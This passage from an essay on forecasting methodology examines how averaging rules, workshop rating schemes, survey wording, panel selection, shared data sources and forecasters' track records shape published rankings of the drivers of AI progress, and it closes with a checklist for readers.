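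Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, show how much the method of averaging can matter. They helped write AI 2027, a scenario in which AI goes from fully automated programming to superintelligence during 2027. When they averaged by category of prediction, AI was advancing at 58–66% of the pace they had predicted. Averaging over individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but they consider this approach a worse indicator.

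Averaging over predictions can give a different result from averaging over categories when the categories differ in size. For example, if eight predictions in one category are running at 90% of the expected pace and two in another are at 30%, the average over predictions is 78%, but the average over categories is 60%.

### Multiplying importance by uncertainty

In scenario workshops, participants judge how uncertain each driver is as well as how important it is. Suppose they rate both from 1 to 5 and the organisers multiply the ratings:

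| Driver | Importance | Uncertainty | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Regulation | 4 | 5 | 20 |
| Public opinion | 3 | 4 | 12 |

Compute comes last, although the group considers it the most important of the three, so a team that uses the top two as its scenario axes will leave it out. Adding the ratings instead of multiplying them still puts compute last, with 6 against 9 and 7.

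The uncertainty rating itself can also be misleading. Suppose five of ten participants are sure that the supply of chips will keep growing, and the other five are just as sure that it will stall. All ten give chips a 1 for uncertainty, so the workshop records the driver as settled even though the group disagrees about it.

Statisticians avoid this mistake by separating two parts of the variation in a set of forecasts:

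total variance = average variance within each expert's forecast + variance between the experts' central forecasts

In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) applied this kind of split to LEAP, a regular survey of AI forecasts, and found that each part accounted for roughly half of the variation. A workshop that asks people only how unsure they feel could therefore miss a large part of the uncertainty. Organisers can avoid this by asking each participant for a forecast, such as a range for chip production in 2030, and comparing the ranges.

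### What wording does to experts' answers

In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, Grace and colleagues randomly gave respondents different versions of the same question, so differences between the answers are unlikely to come from differences between the people. One question was about when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

Some respondents estimated how many years it would take for the event to become 10%, 50% and 90% likely. Others estimated the probability that it would happen within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. The 50% date was 17 years away in the first format and 34 in the second. Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, so they gave the two equal weight.

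The survey also had one version about tasks and another about occupations. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task by 2047, and the same chance for every occupation by 2116. Since occupations consist of tasks, the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks, but it was 69 years later. The gap was also more than 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

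The wording, "tasks" or "occupations", may not explain all of this. Before answering, respondents who received the occupations version had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, which may have brought more obstacles to mind. Only the tasks version included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Grace and colleagues also suspect that some people thought about physical work only when they read "occupations".

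These experiments concern dates, so they only suggest what might happen to rankings. A change of wording would alter the order of the drivers only if it affected the ratings of some more than others. That seems quite likely, because a question about what "drives" progress may make people think of research, while a question about what "limits" it may make them think of electricity. Organisers could easily test this by giving each version to a random half of their panel.

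### Who takes part and what they are given

If half of the variation in forecasts comes from disagreement between individuals, a different panel can easily give a different answer. In the 2023 survey, respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected machines to outperform people at every task 11 years sooner than other respondents did.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a similar spread from the LEAP round of April and May 2026. Superforecasters, who had been unusually accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments, gave a median date of 2028 for when AI would complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time. The median date was 2030 among AI experts and 2037 among members of the public.

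The Centre for Future Generations consulted 20 outside experts for its scenarios and left out anyone with a direct industry affiliation to keep out commercial interests. This also excluded the people who see unpublished training results. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reviews forecasts covering 18 months of progress and finds that the heads of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic, while AI experts, superforecasters and the public were all too cautious. Company leaders can influence the outcomes they predict, and they benefit when investors believe them, so their accuracy over one period isn't a reason to let them decide the rankings. But a panel without anyone from industry probably knows less about the newest methods.

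Workshop participants usually receive a briefing pack beforehand, and its examples can affect their answers. Grace and colleagues describe an extreme case from a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues, in which college graduates estimated the risk that AI poses to human existence. Their answers differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on the question's format, and were much lower when they saw example odds for unlikely events. Ratings on a five-point scale can't vary that much, but a pack full of charts about compute might still raise compute's rating.

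Organisers may also choose the drivers themselves before showing experts a draft. The Centre for Future Generations selected its factors internally before showing draft scenarios to outside experts. Their comments led the team to add, for example, a second ending to its arms-race scenario. The changes the team describes mostly concern events and endings, not the list of factors.

A facilitator can influence a live discussion by deciding which points get more time. In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) gave groups of students information about candidates for a student office. When the best candidate's strengths were divided among the members, the groups talked mostly about what everyone already knew and often chose someone else. A panel on AI may likewise overlook what the only member who understands electricity grids knows, unless the facilitator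 asks what each participant knows that the others don't.

The anonymity that Delphi organisers rely on removes some but not all social pressure. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz and colleagues (2011) asked students factual questions several times. When the students could see one another's estimates, their answers moved closer together without the group becoming more accurate. Organisers who want independent judgements should therefore collect and keep a first set of answers before showing anyone a summary.

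The period a study covers can also change the ranking. A new chip factory takes years to build, so a decision to start one has little effect on chip supply over the next 12 months but may matter a great deal over the next ten years.

The organisation behind a study also decides what would be useful to know. The Centre for Future Generations chose its first 25 factors by asking whether each could change important decisions about policy, investment or research. It then dropped the chip factors as "upstream", along with a breakthrough in the supply of high-quality text and a global economic crisis that would make funding scarce. This left no factors about compute, data or money in its final nine.

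Yet the think tank projects only two quantities for every scenario, and one of them is the size of the largest training run. Its starting assumptions for the run's annual growth range from 2.5-fold if AI plateaus to 3.5-fold if it takes off.

Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. This is also good advice for institutions that rank the drivers of AI development, although an independent institution can still choose factors to suit its readers.

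### Why agreement between studies can mislead

When several studies name the same main driver, they may all rely on one source. The Centre for Future Generations took its historical figures for training compute from Epoch AI's database and used projections from Epoch AI and AI 2027 as upper limits. The British and OECD scenario teams and both international assessments also used Epoch AI's data.

Some of the same people also contributed to more than one study. The think tank's outside experts included Anson Ho of Epoch AI, Lifland and Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, and Hamish Hobbs and Dexter Docherty, who worked on the OECD scenarios. Sarma and colleagues thank Kokotajlo for feedback on their review. They are all sensible people to ask, but a second study that consults them is not an independent check on the first.

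A formula from statistics shows how much this matters. Suppose n studies make errors of similar size, and the correlation between the errors of any two is ρ, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The studies are then worth

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent ones. With six studies and a correlation of 0.6, the result is 6/4, or 1.5. Even an unlimited number of such studies would be worth less than two. Nobody seems to have measured ρ for studies of AI's drivers, so 0.6 is only an illustration.

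Using a good shared source is still better than having each team make its own poor estimate. If Epoch AI's compute figures are right, everyone who uses them benefits. But agreement among those users adds little evidence that the figures are right.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam questions forecasts based on METR's time-horizon concept and data, including AI 2027 and several other well-known ones. Naam argues that figures from inside OpenAI and Google show AI succeeding only on much shorter tasks in everyday work. OpenAI's own horizon at an 80% success rate also grew far more slowly from June to October than these forecasts suggest.

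If Naam is right, the forecasts share the same error, and their agreement makes that error look like a well-established result. But a company's internal figures depend on which tasks its staff give to AI, so they aren't a perfect measure of what the systems can do. Naam acknowledges that METR knows its tasks are tidier than real work and is trying to improve them.

### How expert panels have fared

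Forecasts with dates and numbers can be checked, and most expert panels have expected AI to advance more slowly than it did. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* examines a 2022 tournament. According to Hadshar and the institute, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months making forecasts and writing arguments to persuade one another. The table shows the probability each group gave to four results that AI later achieved.

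| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

A single low-probability outcome wouldn't prove much, because unlikely things do happen. Four surprises in the same direction are stronger evidence, but they aren't independent, since anyone who underestimated how quickly language models would improve was likely to get all four wrong.

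The experts did better on AI, but the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions with known outcomes, which also covered subjects such as energy and weapons. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but not enough to beat that rule. The institute points out that simple rules did well partly because many questions concerned rare events or things that change slowly, so this doesn't show that extrapolation will always be more accurate.

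Later panels have made similar mistakes. In late 2025, the median LEAP expert predicted that the best score on a set of hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader commented that this was 5 of 15 problems, and that earlier models had already solved 3 between them. The expert forecast was still much too low, but the jump was smaller than it looks in percentages.

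In the spring 2026 round, experts and superforecasters predicted how long a software task AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The best result at the time was 1.5 hours, and the median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 hours for superforecasters. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The panel had expected the task length to more than double in about eight months, but most of that increase came in under three weeks.

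Some forecasts have been too cautious, but AI 2027 overestimated the pace of AI progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo found that AI had advanced at roughly 65% of the pace in the scenario, and they raised that estimate to about 75% in July 2026 as more data came in.

Forecasters who get the dates wrong may still be right about the causes. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra published Biological Anchors, a forecast that compared the growth of effective compute with several guesses at how much AGI would need. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* argues that her main premise held up very well, because AI has improved largely through more compute. But her forecast centred on the 2050s, which was about twenty years too late according to the article.

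In March 2025, Todd named four drivers that he expected to keep advancing AI through 2028: pretraining, reinforcement learning, compute at inference, and the software that turns models into agents. All four have continued to advance AI so far, but his predictions of what AI could do by the end of 2026 were too modest.

A forecaster's record on dates is therefore only weak evidence of whether they rank the drivers correctly. Rankings are also much harder to check than dated forecasts. We can check whether AI won a gold medal by 2025, but no event in 2030 will show whether compute was "more important" than algorithms. The spring 2026 round of LEAP included a question about what would enable or block AGI by 2040, but the institute's summary gives no ranking of the answers.

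### AI as a tool for foresight

The World Economic Forum's *AI in Strategic Foresight* (2025), written with the OECD, reports that about two-thirds of the 167 foresight practitioners it surveyed in 55 countries used AI in their work by mid-2025. Of those users, 69% used it for analysing or clustering trends, 63% for developing scenarios and 60% for horizon scanning.

Most practitioners use AI for early research, such as collecting and summarising documents, and the World Economic Forum estimates that this use increases speed by about 10–15%. Some also have it suggest scenarios or look for blind spots in their own analysis. Very few have built it into the whole process, with AI collecting signals continuously. The survey's respondents came from three professional networks, so they may not represent the whole field.

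Their main worry was that AI often produces unreliable, shallow or unoriginal work. Some also mentioned its dependence on English-language, Western and historical material. This is a serious problem for horizon scanning, which aims to find things few people have written about. If an AI system sorts thousands of articles by theme, those on chips and data centres will form large, obvious clusters, but a promising training method described in two Korean papers may not form a cluster at all.

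Shared tools create the same difficulty as shared data. Survey respondents mentioned Copilot, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini most often. Two teams that ask the same model for a list of drivers will probably get much the same list, even if they work separately. The survey covered how people use AI but not whether it changes their conclusions, so the size of this effect is unknown.

Researchers have started using AI to write the reviews too. Sarma and colleagues used GPT 5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus for most of the drafting, while they directed the work, checked facts and revised the text. They disclose this, so readers can decide how closely to check the result. Only 27% of the AI users in the practitioner survey said their organisation had formal ethical guidelines for such work.

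AI systems can also make forecasts. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that professional human forecasters beat them in each of four quarterly contests from mid-2024 to mid-2025, though one of the gaps was small enough to be chance. Researchers who claim that language models already match superforecasters usually test them on questions whose answers are already known, and those answers can leak into the test. Organisers therefore don't yet have a good reason to replace a human panel with models.

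### Checks for a published ranking

Readers can test a ranking of AI's drivers without repeating the study:

1. Find the exact question that participants answered. "What has contributed most?" and "What will limit progress next?" can have different correct answers.
2. Look for the full set of answers and count them another way. If a different reasonable rule changes the winner, treat the leading drivers as tied.
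3. If the study uses scenarios, look for the drivers that participants rated as important but certain. They may be in an appendix or a separate list.
4. See whether the organisers split one driver into several entries or merged several into one, and whether undoing this would change the order.
5. Check how many participants had worked on the largest models, who paid for the study, and whether either fact favours a particular answer.
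6. Trace the figures behind the top drivers to their original source. If two studies lead back to the same dataset, count them as one piece of evidence on that point.
7. Find out whether AI selected or summarised the material, and whether a person read the originals.
8. Look for a prediction that could turn out to be false, such as how much longer AI's time horizon would take to double if training compute grew half as fast. If there isn't one, treat the ranking as a record of what the participants believed.
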